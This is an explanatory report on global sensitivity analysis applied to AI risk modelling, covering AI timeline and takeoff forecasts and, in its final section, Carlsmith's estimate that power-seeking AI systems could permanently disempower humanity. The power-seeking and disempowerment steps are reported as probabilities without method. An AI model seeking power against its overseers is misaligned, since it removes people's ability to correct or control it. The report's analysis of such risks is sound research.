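*Learning Global Sensitivity Indices from Observational Data* (2026) describes an input's total index, T, as the share of variance that would remain if one could fix every other input. For M, this means finding the variance of P as M alone changes, with D and C fixed, and averaging it over all nine settings of D and C. The average is 211, and dividing it by the total variance of P gives a T of 0.89. The gap between an input's total and first-order indices, 7 percentage points for M, is the share of variance it contributes jointly with other inputs.

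Each input's share of the variance depends on which output the analyst studies. The table gives these shares, in percent, for P, the logarithm of P, and the conclusion, which is coded as 1 if P exceeds 7 percent and 0 otherwise. It assumes that the inputs are independent and that each has three equally likely values.

| Input | P, first-order | P, total | Log P, both indices | Conclusion, first-order | Conclusion, total |
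|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 82 | 89 | 91 | 86 | 95 |
| D | 8 | 13 | 6.5 | 1 | 11 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 11 |

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, log P = log D + log M + log(1 − 0.6C), so the interactions disappear and the two indices are equal. This scale suits someone who treats a rise from 1 to 2 percent as equal to a rise from 20 to 40 percent. A government comparing expected losses should use P itself, because the second rise adds twenty times as much expected loss.

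D and C each have a first-order index of about 1 percent for the conclusion and a total index of about 11 percent, so nearly all of their influence comes through combinations, such as the one that produced 6.4 percent above. An analyst who dropped every input with a small first-order index would drop both and miss that case. *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks* (2024) instead uses the total index to simplify a model, treating an input as safe to fix at any reasonable value when its total index is small.

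Tadepalli also measures how much each input affects whether the explosion happens. Learning the rate of efficiency progress, meaning how quickly the computing power needed for a fixed set of tasks falls, would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty. The other inputs would remove 24 percent in total. Learning any one input alone would not remove the remaining 31 percent, as one would expect when an outcome requires two conditions at once. The explosion happens in none of the draws from the slowest fifth of efficiency progress and in 85 percent of those from the fastest fifth.

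### Inputs that move together

D, M and C are probably not independent, though the example has so far assumed they are. The time available for alignment links M to the other two, and a race between developers could raise D and M while making a slowdown less likely. The York Health Economics Consortium (YHEC), in *Univariate / one-way sensitivity analysis* (2016), warns that one-way analysis ignores such correlations. In the example model, one-way analysis would raise M to 0.6 and leave D and C unchanged, which may be nearly impossible if all three depend on how fast AI progresses.

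In the extreme case, the values that raise risk always occur together, so only three cells of the grid are possible, with P at 1.6, 13.1 and 53.6 percent. If these are equally likely, the average is 22.8 percent, compared with 17 percent for independent inputs. The lowest and highest results are the same as before, but each now has a probability of one in three instead of one in 27. A safeguard that costs 20 percent as much as the harm would be worth adopting with these correlated inputs but not with independent ones, even though each input has the same distribution in both cases.

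Correlation can also reduce the average. Suppose hard alignment produces frightening accidents that persuade governments to cooperate, so M and C are always both high or both low. If D remains independent, the average falls to 14.9 percent. An analyst therefore has to consider why inputs would move together before deciding whether assuming independence overstates or understates the risk.

Monte Carlo simulation handles dependent inputs easily, since the analyst can draw them jointly, but Sobol indices handle them badly. If the three inputs move in perfect step, learning any one of them reveals the other two, so each has a first-order index of 100 percent and the indices add up to 300 percent. The standard formulas for estimating the indices assume independence, though Kozlova and Yeomans cite newer methods that work with dependent inputs. The analyst can also treat closely linked inputs as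 a group and calculate a single index for the group, which *Is VARS more intuitive and efficient than Sobol' indices?* (2020) notes the theory allows. Another option is to put the common cause into the model. If the speed of AI progress determines both D and M, the analyst can vary that speed and calculate D and M from it.

### Morris screening

A model with three inputs and one formula runs almost instantly. A simulation of the world economy with 30 inputs might take an hour per run, and computing Sobol indices takes N(p + 2) runs, where p is the number of inputs and N is the size of the base sample. With N at 1,000, that makes 32,000 runs, which would take more than three and a half years on one machine.

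In 1991 the statistician Max Morris proposed a way to find the inputs that hardly matter using fewer model runs. The analyst starts at a random point in the input space, changes one input by a fixed step and records how much the output changes. From the new point, the analyst changes the next input, and continues until every input has changed once. With p inputs, this path takes p + 1 runs. The analyst repeats this from other random starting points, often about ten in all, to get one measured effect per input from each path.

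The average size of an input's effects measures its overall importance. The average ignores signs because positive and negative effects could otherwise cancel out. The spread of the effects indicates whether the input interacts with others or has a nonlinear effect. In the example model, raising D by 0.1 adds 0.3 points of risk when M is low and C is high, but 5.6 points when M is high and C is low. That spread would reveal an interaction that the one-way table did not show.

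Morris screening changes one input at a time, but Saltelli and colleagues classify it as a global method because it does so at many points in the input space. It ranks inputs by importance without dividing the output variance among them. It works well as a preliminary step. With 30 inputs, ten paths through the input space take 310 runs, after which the analyst can hold the unimportant inputs constant and use the remaining computing time on the rest.

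### Scenario discovery

Scenario discovery starts from a policy and searches for the conditions under which it fails. Analysts developed it for decisions under deep uncertainty, where the people involved cannot agree on probabilities. *A New Analytic Method for Finding Policy-Relevant Scenarios* (Groves and Lempert, 2007) describes an early application to water management in California. Groves and Lempert ran simulation models many times and statistically analyzed the runs to find the scenarios that mattered most to decision-makers' choices, instead of writing scenarios in advance.

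The analyst chooses a policy, runs the model across the full ranges of the inputs and labels each run as a success or a failure. An algorithm then looks for simple regions, such as "M below 0.1 and C above 0.5", that contain many failures and few successes. The usual algorithm is the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), which Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen (2015) describe as a lenient form of hill climbing. PRIM starts with the whole input space and removes one thin slice at a time, each time keeping the part where failures are most concentrated.

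A region's coverage is the share of all failures that fall inside it, and its density is the share of runs inside it that are failures. In the example model, the policy of adopting the safeguard fails when P is below 7 percent, which happens in 10 cells. The region where M is low contains nine of these failures and no successes, so its coverage is 90 percent and its density is 100 percent. Extending the region to central M adds the tenth failure but also eight successes, which lowers the density to 56 percent. A better description keeps the original region and adds a second small one where M is central, D is low and C is high. Together, the two regions mean that the government would regret the safeguard if alignment turns out to be easy, or if it is moderately hard while dangerous AI is unlikely and a slowdown is likely.

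Density is a proportion of runs, so it is a probability only if the analyst sampled the inputs according to their probabilities. The method works without such sampling. Readers judge for themselves whether the conditions for failure are plausible, which makes the method suitable for an input as hard to estimate as C.

The main drawback is the number of runs required. Bryant's *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms* describes searches through hundreds to millions of them. *REDS* (2019) trains a machine-learning model on a small set of simulations, uses it to label many more points, and gives the enlarged set to the search algorithm. In its experiments, this reduced the number of simulations by 50 to 75 percent on average.

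The table compares the costs, with 1,000 basic draws for Monte Carlo and Sobol and ten paths for Morris.

| Method | Runs with 3 inputs | Runs with 10 inputs | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way analysis | 7 | 21 | A first look, and models that add up their inputs |
| Three-value grid | 27 | 59,049 | Small models, where readers can inspect every combination |
| Morris screening | 40 | 110 | Finding inputs that can be left out |
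| Monte Carlo simulation | 1,000 | 1,000 | The average and range of the output, with correlated inputs if needed |
| Sobol indices | 5,000 | 12,000 | Dividing the uncertainty among independent inputs |
| Scenario discovery | Hundreds or more | Hundreds to millions | Finding when a policy fails, without agreed probabilities |

Choosing among the more thorough methods may matter less than setting the input ranges carefully. *Global sensitivity analysis workflows and rankings* (2025) applied several of these methods to three simulators and found that they generally ranked the inputs in similar orders, but that how the ranges were specified was critical for every method.

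### How often researchers vary inputs together

Saltelli and colleagues reviewed highly cited papers from 2012 to 2017 across 19 subject areas, from medicine to economics. Of the 280 papers they kept, 41 percent varied inputs together, 34 percent varied them one at a time, and 25 percent either had no sensitivity analysis or did not make the method clear. At least 61 percent of the papers used nonlinear models, for which varying inputs one at a time is inadequate, and only 7 percent used clearly linear models.

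The share of papers that fail depends on how one treats the unclear cases. It is 42 percent in the review's abstract. In the conclusion it is up to 65 percent, but still more than 20 percent if every model of unclear form was linear. The reviewers suspect that ordinary practice is worse, since these papers were among the most cited in their fields.

Later counts in particular fields support that suspicion. Kozlova and Yeomans examined 131 papers on real options, a method for valuing the flexibility to delay or change an investment. They found that 66 percent used one-way analysis, 22 percent used two-way analysis, and only four papers used a global method. All of the papers mentioned sensitivity analysis in their title, abstract or keywords, so the sample favoured authors who cared about it. Puy, Bacon and colleagues (2025), in *Socio-environmental modeling shows physics-like confidence*,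 looked at 2,942 papers that used water models. Only 978 mentioned uncertainty or sensitivity in the title, abstract or keywords, and 30 percent of those ran a technical sensitivity analysis. The median analysis varied seven inputs, though two widely used models have 30 and 44 inputs.

Methods are more mixed in medicine. *Health economic evaluation of health promotion and disease prevention in Germany* found one-way analysis in 87 percent of the 117 modelling studies that tested sensitivity, but 47 percent also ran a probabilistic analysis, which draws the inputs at random. Only 8 percent looked for a threshold at which the conclusion changes. *A systematic review of mathematical models for soil-transmitted helminthiasis control strategies* covered 42 studies of how to control intestinal worms. Of these, 22 included a sensitivity analysis, of which 19 used local methods and four used global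 ones.

None of these reviews covers AI risk models, but the reasons Saltelli and colleagues give for why researchers vary one input at a time would apply to them too. When only one input changes, any change in the result must come from that input, which makes the analysis easy to explain. Many researchers have never learned the alternatives, and those who copy the method of a famous paper may copy its faults. Changing many inputs at once also makes a model more likely to crash or produce absurd results. Saltelli and colleagues count this as an advantage, because it exposes mistakes in the model that don't show up at the central values.

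Studies in medicine and economics often use a Monte Carlo simulation to measure the uncertainty in a result and a one-way analysis, which varies one input at a time, to explain it. Such a study can report a sound range for its result but attribute the width of that range to the wrong inputs.

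## Which assumptions move AI timeline forecasts most?

In the example model, D is the chance that someone builds dangerous AI within the period, so estimating it realistically requires forecasting when such AI might be built. Forecasters have published several models of when powerful AI will arrive, usually with some test of which inputs change the date. In the recent models, most of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about how fast AI capabilities are growing and how much capability a milestone requires, both of which an influential earlier forecast left out.

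### A forecast from past failures

In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funds work on AI risk, Tom Davidson asked what someone should believe about the date of artificial general intelligence (AGI) before considering how close AI systems have come to it. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as a human. His imagined forecaster knows only how much effort researchers have made since the field began in 1956 and that they have not yet succeeded.

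The method treats that effort as a series of trials, any of which could have produced AGI. It has four inputs. The first-trial probability, 1/N, is roughly how easy AGI looked at the start. The number of virtual successes, k, controls how quickly failures lower the estimated chance of success. The forecaster also has to choose the date when serious work began and the definition of a trial, which can be a calendar year or a fixed percentage increase in research effort or in computing power. After n failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

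1 / (N + n/k).

With k at 1 and one trial a year, the chance of success in the 16 years to the end of 2036 works out as

P = 16 / (N + n + 15).

Counting from 1956 gives 64 failures. Laplace's rule of succession sets the first-trial probability at one half, so N is 2 and P is 20 percent. Davidson rejected that starting point because it implies a 91 percent chance of AGI within the first ten years of research. Davidson's central value for the first-trial probability, 1/300, gives a P of 4 percent.

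The report includes a one-way analysis, with the other inputs at Laplace's values.

| Input | Values tested | Chance of AGI by 2036 | End that brings AGI sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of serious work | 1800 to 2000 | 7 to 43% | Late |
| Definition of a trial | Calendar year, researcher-year and others | 14 to 71% | Researcher-year |
| Virtual successes | 0.5 and 1 | 11 to 20% | High |
| First-trial probability | 1/10,000 to 1/2 | 0.1 to 20% | High |

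The definition of a trial has the widest range in percentage points, and the first-trial probability has one of the narrowest. Davidson still singled out the first-trial probability because it is the only input that can bring the answer close to zero and its plausible values span several orders of magnitude. The table also exaggerates the effect of the start date. Moving that date from 1956 to 2000 raises P from 20 to 43 percent when N is 2, but only from 4.2 to 4.8 percent when N is 300.

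For the overall forecast, Davidson averaged over several definitions of a trial and reserved some probability for AGI being impossible.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability, per calendar year | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Weight on a start in 2000 instead of 1956 | 0% | 15% | 80% |
| Initial weight on trials defined by compute | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
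| Chance of AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |

Davidson's separate results for each definition of a trial are more informative than these three forecasts, which change almost every assumption at once. With calendar-year trials starting in 1956, using the high first-trial probability instead of the low one raises the chance from 1 to 9 percent. With the central first-trial probability, defining trials by compute instead of calendar years raises the chance from 4 to 15 percent, because compute was growing so fast that many more trials would take place by 2036. The definition of a trial therefore matters at least as much as the first-trial probability.

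Past failures to build AGI change the forecast little. With N at 300, the chance of success over the next 16 years was 5.1 percent before the first trial and 4.2 percent after 64 failures. Anyone who used this method and put the chance far below 5 percent must have expected from the outset that AGI would take centuries. The method's main weakness is that it leaves out what AI systems can already do, the evidence later models rely on most.

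### Distance divided by speed

Davidson's 2023 model of takeoff measures AI progress in effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Takeoff begins when AI can do 20 percent of cognitive tasks and ends when it can do all of them. Its length is approximately

takeoff time = gap in effective compute / speed of crossing it,

with the gap in factors of ten and the speed in factors of ten per year. Davidson's slides give about three years for the median case, half a year for an aggressive one and 16 years for a conservative one. The longest is 32 times the shortest, but neither input has to vary that much. If the gap and the speed each varied by a factor of 5.7, their worst combination would produce the whole range. The speed also rises during the crossing, because AI that can do some research tasks helps with the rest.

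Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* lets readers change the model's parameters. It includes a Monte Carlo analysis of 10,000 samples and a second one with a more aggressive distribution for the compute needed to automate every task. It also compares the importance of the parameters in what Epoch AI calls a superficial sensitivity analysis.

According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Davidson's model with its original settings put AGI in 2040, but compute and algorithms both improved faster than Davidson expected. With the newer data, the same model gives a median in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Faster growth also shortens takeoff. If effective compute grew by 50 percent more factors of ten per year than the median case assumes, a three-year takeoff would last two years.

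### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's model, released in December 2025, predicts when AI will be able to do all of an AI company's coding work (the "Automated Coder") and how quickly superintelligence will follow. It estimates how METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete, grows with effective compute. The forecaster chooses the time horizon an Automated Coder would need, and the model extends the trend to find the effective compute required.

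As effective compute approaches that level, AI takes over a growing share of coding. Researchers can then run experiments faster, though limited compute for experiments slows them down. Better experiments improve the software, which raises effective compute again. After the Automated Coder, the main source of acceleration is research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. The next milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher, which matches the best human researchers in taste and makes human researchers unnecessary.

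Some of the model's 33 parameters rest on data, and the AI Futures Project describes the others as intuitive guesses. The project published a basic sensitivity analysis and put the five most influential parameters on the main sliders of its website. The predicted date of the Automated Coder depends especially on the current doubling time of the time horizon, the time horizon an Automated Coder needs, and whether each doubling is easier than the last. The speed of takeoff depends most on how quickly AI's research taste improves with effective compute.

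### Does each doubling get easier?

This last input for the Automated Coder is the doubling difficulty growth factor. If it is 1, each doubling of the time horizon requires the same increase in effective compute. If it is below 1, each doubling requires a smaller increase than the one before, so the horizon grows faster than exponentially and eventually becomes infinite.

Kokotajlo, the project's leader, favours a value below 1. An AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, so if such an AI ever arrives, the trend must bend upwards. One objection is that this argument concerns the unit of measurement more than the speed of progress. An AI's horizon could become infinite because of how researchers define a very long task, even if its coding ability did not change. The upward bend should bring the Automated Coder closer only to the extent that a very long horizon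 shows that AI can replace programmers, which the developers believe it would.

In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, Thomas Kwa reports that changing this one parameter can move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The later date corresponds to a factor of 1, but Kokotajlo made the same change and got 2034 or 2035, and another user of the website got 2042.

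The dates differ because the effect of this parameter depends on the others, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose the horizon is half an hour today, the next doubling takes 5.5 months, and each later doubling takes g times as long as the one before. The time needed for n doublings is

5.5 × (1 − gⁿ) / (1 − g) months,

or 5.5n months when g is 1. The table gives the number of years until the horizon reaches one, three or 125 years of human work, counting 2,000 hours to a year.

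| g | 1 year of work | 3 years of work | 125 years of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (doublings speed up) | 3.3 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| 1 (steady) | 5.5 | 6.2 | 8.7 |
| 1.05 (doublings slow down) | 7.3 | 8.6 | 13.9 |

The required horizon hardly matters when g is 0.9, because the horizon becomes infinite after 55 months. But when g is 1, people who disagree about the required horizon can have forecasts more than three years apart. In December 2025 Kokotajlo thought an Automated Coder would need a horizon of three years, while Eli Lifland, another of the model's developers, thought it would need about 125 years. Setting g to 1 therefore delays Lifland's forecast much more than Kokotajlo's.

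The full model spreads the dates further because it measures each doubling in effective compute rather than months, and it assumes that growth in computing power will slow. A forecast with more doublings left therefore runs further into the slow period. The website's default settings may also have contributed to the confusion. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, they changed from Lifland's to Kokotajlo's, so two people who moved the same slider before and after the change would have started from different values. The dates of 2042 and 2049 probably reflect settings closer to Lifland's.

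The factor also appears to affect the length of takeoff, even though it only sets the date of the Automated Coder. One user found that raising it from 0.9 to 1 lengthened the time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence from 2.7 years to more than four. A developer checked this by delaying the Automated Coder in two ways. Raising the factor to 0.99 moved its arrival to January 2040, and lengthening the current doubling time to 9.5 months moved it to December 2039. Takeoff lasted four years and two months in both cases. The developer concluded that takeoff was slower mostly because it started later, when computing power would be growing more slowly.

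### What moved the forecasts in 2026

Kokotajlo's December settings put the Automated Coder in 2029. Replacing faster-than-exponential growth in the horizon with exponential growth moved it to 2034. But if the horizon was already doubling every four months, as recent data suggested, exponential growth gave 2030. The current doubling time, which can be measured, could thus offset most of the delay from assuming exponential growth.

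The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened its estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland, because METR's new set of tasks showed a faster trend and new models stayed on it. Kokotajlo also lowered the required horizon from three years to one after seeing what Claude Opus 4.6 could do. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. In the simplified calculation with g at 0.9, Kokotajlo's shorter doubling time brings the forecast forward by 11 months, and the lower horizon requirement brings it forward by less than two.

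In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other ways to estimate the compute an Automated Coder needs. They acknowledged that nobody knows what horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, and that disagreement about the growth factor can lead to vastly different predictions. Their preferred alternative is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. The simplest version assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

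time to the Automated Coder = T × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1)).

Here u is the uplift today, U is the uplift an Automated Coder would give, and T is the doubling time. Kokotajlo's medians were u = 2, U = 20 and T = 5 months, which give 21 months from August 2026. The next table changes one input at a time, using other values from the update.

| Change | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
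| Uplift today is 1.04, about the lowest Kokotajlo considers possible | Spring 2030 |
| Uplift today is 4, the average in an Anthropic staff survey | September 2027 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months, the survey trend after a correction | November 2027 |
| Automated Coder needs an uplift of 32, the full model's median | September 2028 |

The requirement now has little effect on the forecast. Raising it from 20 to 32 adds less than four months, whereas raising the required horizon from one year to 125 years adds more than three years when growth is exponential. The forecast instead depends heavily on how much AI speeds up engineers today, and the evidence on that is poor. The lowest estimate comes from an experiment by METR, which thought the result was biased downwards because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. The highest comes from employees' impressions of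 their own productivity.

The other new method extends the trend in the leading AI company's revenue. Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident because all three methods gave about the same date. But all three feed into the same model of research and compute, and Kokotajlo chose the parameters for each. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the developers may have been subconsciously biased towards values that confirmed their existing views. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between three independent forecasts would be. Brendan Halstead, the third author, instead reduced the model's 70 percent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60 percent, partly to allow for unknown problems.

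Since the August update, all of the developers have forecast when each milestone would arrive if nobody slowed down on purpose. Some had previously forecast its actual arrival, which would include the effect of any deliberate slowdown. An analyst can therefore use the updated dates to set D in a model like the example, where coordination is a separate parameter, without counting a slowdown twice.

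The largest revision came in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues now all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). Kokotajlo, previously the most bullish, had given a 50 percent chance of one before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030. In their model, the Automated Coder comes before the Superhuman AI Researcher, so the new forecast also implies an Automated Coder by 2027.

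The revision depends on how much of the speed-up AI caused, since only that part feeds back into further progress. METR guessed perhaps 80 percent. On a logarithmic scale, 80 percent of a doubling is a factor of 1.7, which would put AI's contribution five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario of a rapid takeoff. METR's range for the total speed-up is 1.3 to 3, which at the same 80 percent would put AI's contribution between 1.2 and 2.4. METR also notes that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

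Others drew weaker conclusions from the same estimate. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 slightly below 50 percent, but would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028. Naam disputes the underlying trend. On OpenAI's internal research tasks, the horizon at 80 percent success grew much more slowly from June to October than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's chart would predict. A forecaster who trusts those data more than the benchmarks should use a longer doubling time, which delays every milestone.

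### A model with eight parameters

Kwa built a smaller model to find out how much of the AI Futures Model's result survives simplification. It has no time horizon and no separate research taste. Its output is f, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, and its main equations are

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × K^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f = σ(v × (log(K × S) − log E)).

S is software efficiency, S′ is its rate of increase, L is human labour, and K is computing power. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. AI can do a fraction f of the tasks and people work only on the rest, so each remaining task gets 1/(1 − f) times as much labour. The exponents α and ζ set how much extra labour and compute contribute.

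The other two parameters matter most. The first, β, measures diminishing returns. Once software is 1,000 times as efficient, keeping its efficiency growing at the same rate takes about eight times the original research input if β is 0.3, and 1,000 times if β is 1. The second, v, is the speed at which extra capability turns into automation. Raising automation from 50 to 73 percent requires effective compute to grow by a factor of e^(1/v).

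| Parameter | Range | End that delays automation |
|---|---|---|
| 1/v, slowness of automation | 1.5 to 4.2 | High |
| β, diminishing returns | 0.3 to 1 | High |
| f in January 2026 | 0.25 to 0.5 | Low |
| Labour's share of research input, α/(α + ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 | Little effect |

Kwa calls these ranges educated guesses. Kwa's forecast assumes that software efficiency initially grows fivefold a year, and that computing power grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards. The median date for 99 percent automation of AI research is 2032.

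For the sensitivity analysis, Kwa fixed one parameter at a time, drew the others at random, and plotted the median automation date. This differs from a standard one-way analysis and avoids the problem that distorted Davidson's table. High values of β and 1/v delayed automation most.

A rough calculation shows why 1/v has such a large effect. At early 2026 growth rates, effective compute rises 13-fold a year. If that rate held and AI could already do 37.5 percent of research tasks, reaching 99 percent would take three years with 1/v at 1.5 and more than eight with 1/v at 4.2. With 1/v in the middle of its range, raising the assumed share of tasks AI can do today from 25 to 50 percent shortens that time by only a little over a year. According to Kwa, labour's share matters little because labour and compute both grow quickly, so research speeds up whichever counts for more.

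Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it. The median is still 2034 with β as high as 0.9, so Kwa argues that later dates require both slow automation and steep diminishing returns. The figures do not quite support this, because Kwa also reports that the median reaches 2036 once 1/v exceeds 3.6, which is inside its range. If the distribution peaks in the middle of that range, about 10 percent of draws exceed 3.6. Slow automation alone could therefore push the median to 2036 or later, though this is unlikely on Kwa's assumptions.

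Kwa's model makes several deliberately conservative assumptions: AI never automates the last fraction of research, the time horizon never bends upwards, and fast progress on automated tasks cannot make up for slow progress on the rest. It still gives dates in the early 2030s, which is evidence that the AI Futures Model's forecasts do not depend entirely on that model's more aggressive features. But Kwa took some of the parameter values from other timeline models, so the agreement is only partly independent. Kwa also doubts that anyone could test the model on earlier data, since little AI research was automated before 2025.

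One of the AI Futures Model's developers replied that Kwa's model gave an implausibly high probability to 99 percent automation before 2040, and doubted that measuring uplift would narrow the forecast much. Kwa agreed that a considered forecast should be more uncertain than the model's output, but defended using uplift. Kwa argued that if AI could do at most 20 percent of research tasks at the start of 2025 and 37.5 percent a year later, automation was already rising too steeply to fit a date as late as 2049.

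The 37.5 percent came from an uplift of 1.6 on the AI Futures Model's website, which the developer then said should have been 1.8. In Kwa's equation, an uplift of 1.8 means 44 percent automation and makes the rise during 2025 a third steeper. This strengthens Kwa's case against 2049. It also supports the developer's complaint that the evidence on uplift is thin, because correcting a guess by 0.2 changes the trend so much.

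### How fast would takeoff be?

Once AI can do all AI research, the forecast no longer depends on human labour. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, by Davidson and Houlden, simulates this period, when AI does the research that improves it, with computing power held constant. The results depend mainly on how much software progress speeds up when AI first takes over the research, the returns to further research, and how far software can improve. The initial speed-up ranges from 2 to 32 times the pace of 2020 to 2024, with a median of 8.

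The returns, r, are the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, so progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1. The table shows how many doublings would happen in the first year if efficiency had doubled every eight months before the speed-up. The eight months and the values of r are invented for illustration, and r is assumed to stay constant until software reaches its limits.

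| Initial speed-up | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.6 | 3 | 4.2 |
| 8 | 6.8 | 12 | Reaches the limits within 5 months |
| 32 | 13.3 | 48 | Reaches the limits within 6 weeks |

The three parameters interact strongly. With r at 0.8, raising the speed-up from 2 to 32 gives only about five times as many doublings, because each doubling takes longer than the last. With r at 1.5 and a speed-up of 8 or more, the limits of software determine how much progress occurs in the year. Forethought assumes that returns fall as software approaches those limits, so progress would slow gradually.

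The AI Futures Model has a similar tipping point but expresses it in terms of research taste. If taste doubles m times for each doubling of effective compute, then with no extra compute or coding each doubling of research speed takes

b = 2^(β/m − 1)

times as long as the last. At the December 2025 medians, with β at 0.315 and m at 0.248, b is 1.2, so improvements in taste alone would not sustain an acceleration. But the medians are close to the tipping point. In 38 percent of simulations m exceeds β, and the doublings get faster.

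Lifland's December settings gave a 26 percent chance of superintelligence within one year of the Automated Coder and a 43 percent chance within three. Lifland raised these estimates to 30 and 60 percent, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy. A growing supply of chips could lead to superintelligence within three years even if software alone could not.

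Early dates and fast takeoffs tend to occur together in the model. In 17 percent of all simulations, b is at or below 0.7, the value from the *AI 2027* forecast. That share rises to 35 percent among simulations in which AI reaches superhuman coding in 2027. This is partly because the developers assumed that coding ability and research taste improve at related speeds. Kokotajlo isn't sure the link holds, because a later takeoff would start with far more computing power, which could make it extremely fast. If the link does hold, a risk model that assumes an earlier date should also assume a shorter takeoff.

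## Which assumptions move estimates of catastrophe most?

A forecast of when powerful AI will arrive supplies only the first factor in an estimate of catastrophe. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) multiplies it by five more to estimate the probability that AI systems will seek power in unintended ways and permanently disempower humanity by 2070. Each factor is the probability of one step, assuming that all the earlier steps have happened. The report covers systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power (such as research, strategy or persuasion), make and carry out plans, and understand what they would gain from power over people.

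| Step | Claim | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | Such systems become possible and affordable to build by 2070 | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| Alignment difficulty | Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| High-impact failures | Some deployed systems do seek power, causing more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
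| Disempowerment | This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| Catastrophe | The loss drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% |

The result is

0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.051,

or about 5 percent. In the terms of the example model, the first two steps give a D of 52 percent and the last four an M of about 10 percent. There is no separate C. Carlsmith discusses regulation, international agreements and bans as possible responses to early failures, so the chance of coordination is already part of the later steps.

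In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the estimate to more than 10 percent, but the note announcing the change gives no new probabilities for the steps. If only one step changed, it must have been alignment difficulty or disempowerment, and its probability must have risen from 40 percent to at least 78 percent. Raising any of the other four steps alone to 100 percent would leave the estimate below 10 percent. Timelines or high-impact failures would bring it to 7.9 percent, incentives to 6.4 percent and catastrophe to 5.4 percent.

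This also limits how much the shorter AI timelines of 2026 can raise the estimate. With those timelines, the probability of the first step is close to 100 percent, but with Carlsmith's other numbers the overall probability stays below 8 percent. An early arrival could also raise the later probabilities. Carlsmith notes that when capabilities grow very rapidly, people have less time to learn from failures and correct them.

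### Where the reviewers disagree

Open Philanthropy asked other researchers to review the draft and give their own probabilities. *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* collects 12 of these reviews. The overall estimates range from 0.00002 percent (the philosopher David Thorstad) to more than 77 percent (the AI safety researcher Nate Soares). Half of the reviewers gave 2 percent or less.

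A small calculation shows which steps divide them. It uses the eight reviewers who answered all six questions, apart from Thorstad, whose answers are so low that they would swamp the rest. The table first puts the eight reviewers' lowest and highest answers into Carlsmith's product, one step at a time. A higher answer always raises the risk. The last column uses each reviewer's full set of answers and divides up the spread in their results. On a logarithmic scale, where the steps add up, each step's share is

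share = Cov(log step, log product) / Var(log product),

and the shares add up to 100 percent.

| Step | Lowest and highest answers | Carlsmith's product with those answers | Share of the spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 25%, 90% | 2.0%, 7.1% | 20% |
| Incentives | 50%, 90% | 3.2%, 5.8% | 2% |
| Alignment difficulty | 15%, 80% | 1.9%, 10.3% | 25% |
| High-impact failures | 10%, 90% | 0.8%, 7.1% | 17% |
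| Disempowerment | 20%, 95% | 2.6%, 12.2% | 25% |
| Catastrophe | 50%, 98% | 2.7%, 5.3% | 11% |

Without Thorstad's estimates, disempowerment moves Carlsmith's product by the most percentage points and ties with alignment difficulty for the largest share of the spread. High-impact failures has the widest proportional range, but only because one anonymous reviewer answered 10 percent, when the next lowest answer was 40 percent. With Thorstad included, alignment difficulty accounts for 48 percent of the spread and disempowerment for 36 percent, because Thorstad gave them probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5 percent, respectively.

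Timelines affect estimates of catastrophe less than they used to. If all eight reviewers put the first step at 100 percent and changed nothing else, the ratio of their highest result to their lowest would fall only from 108 to 42, so most of the disagreement is about what happens after someone builds the systems.

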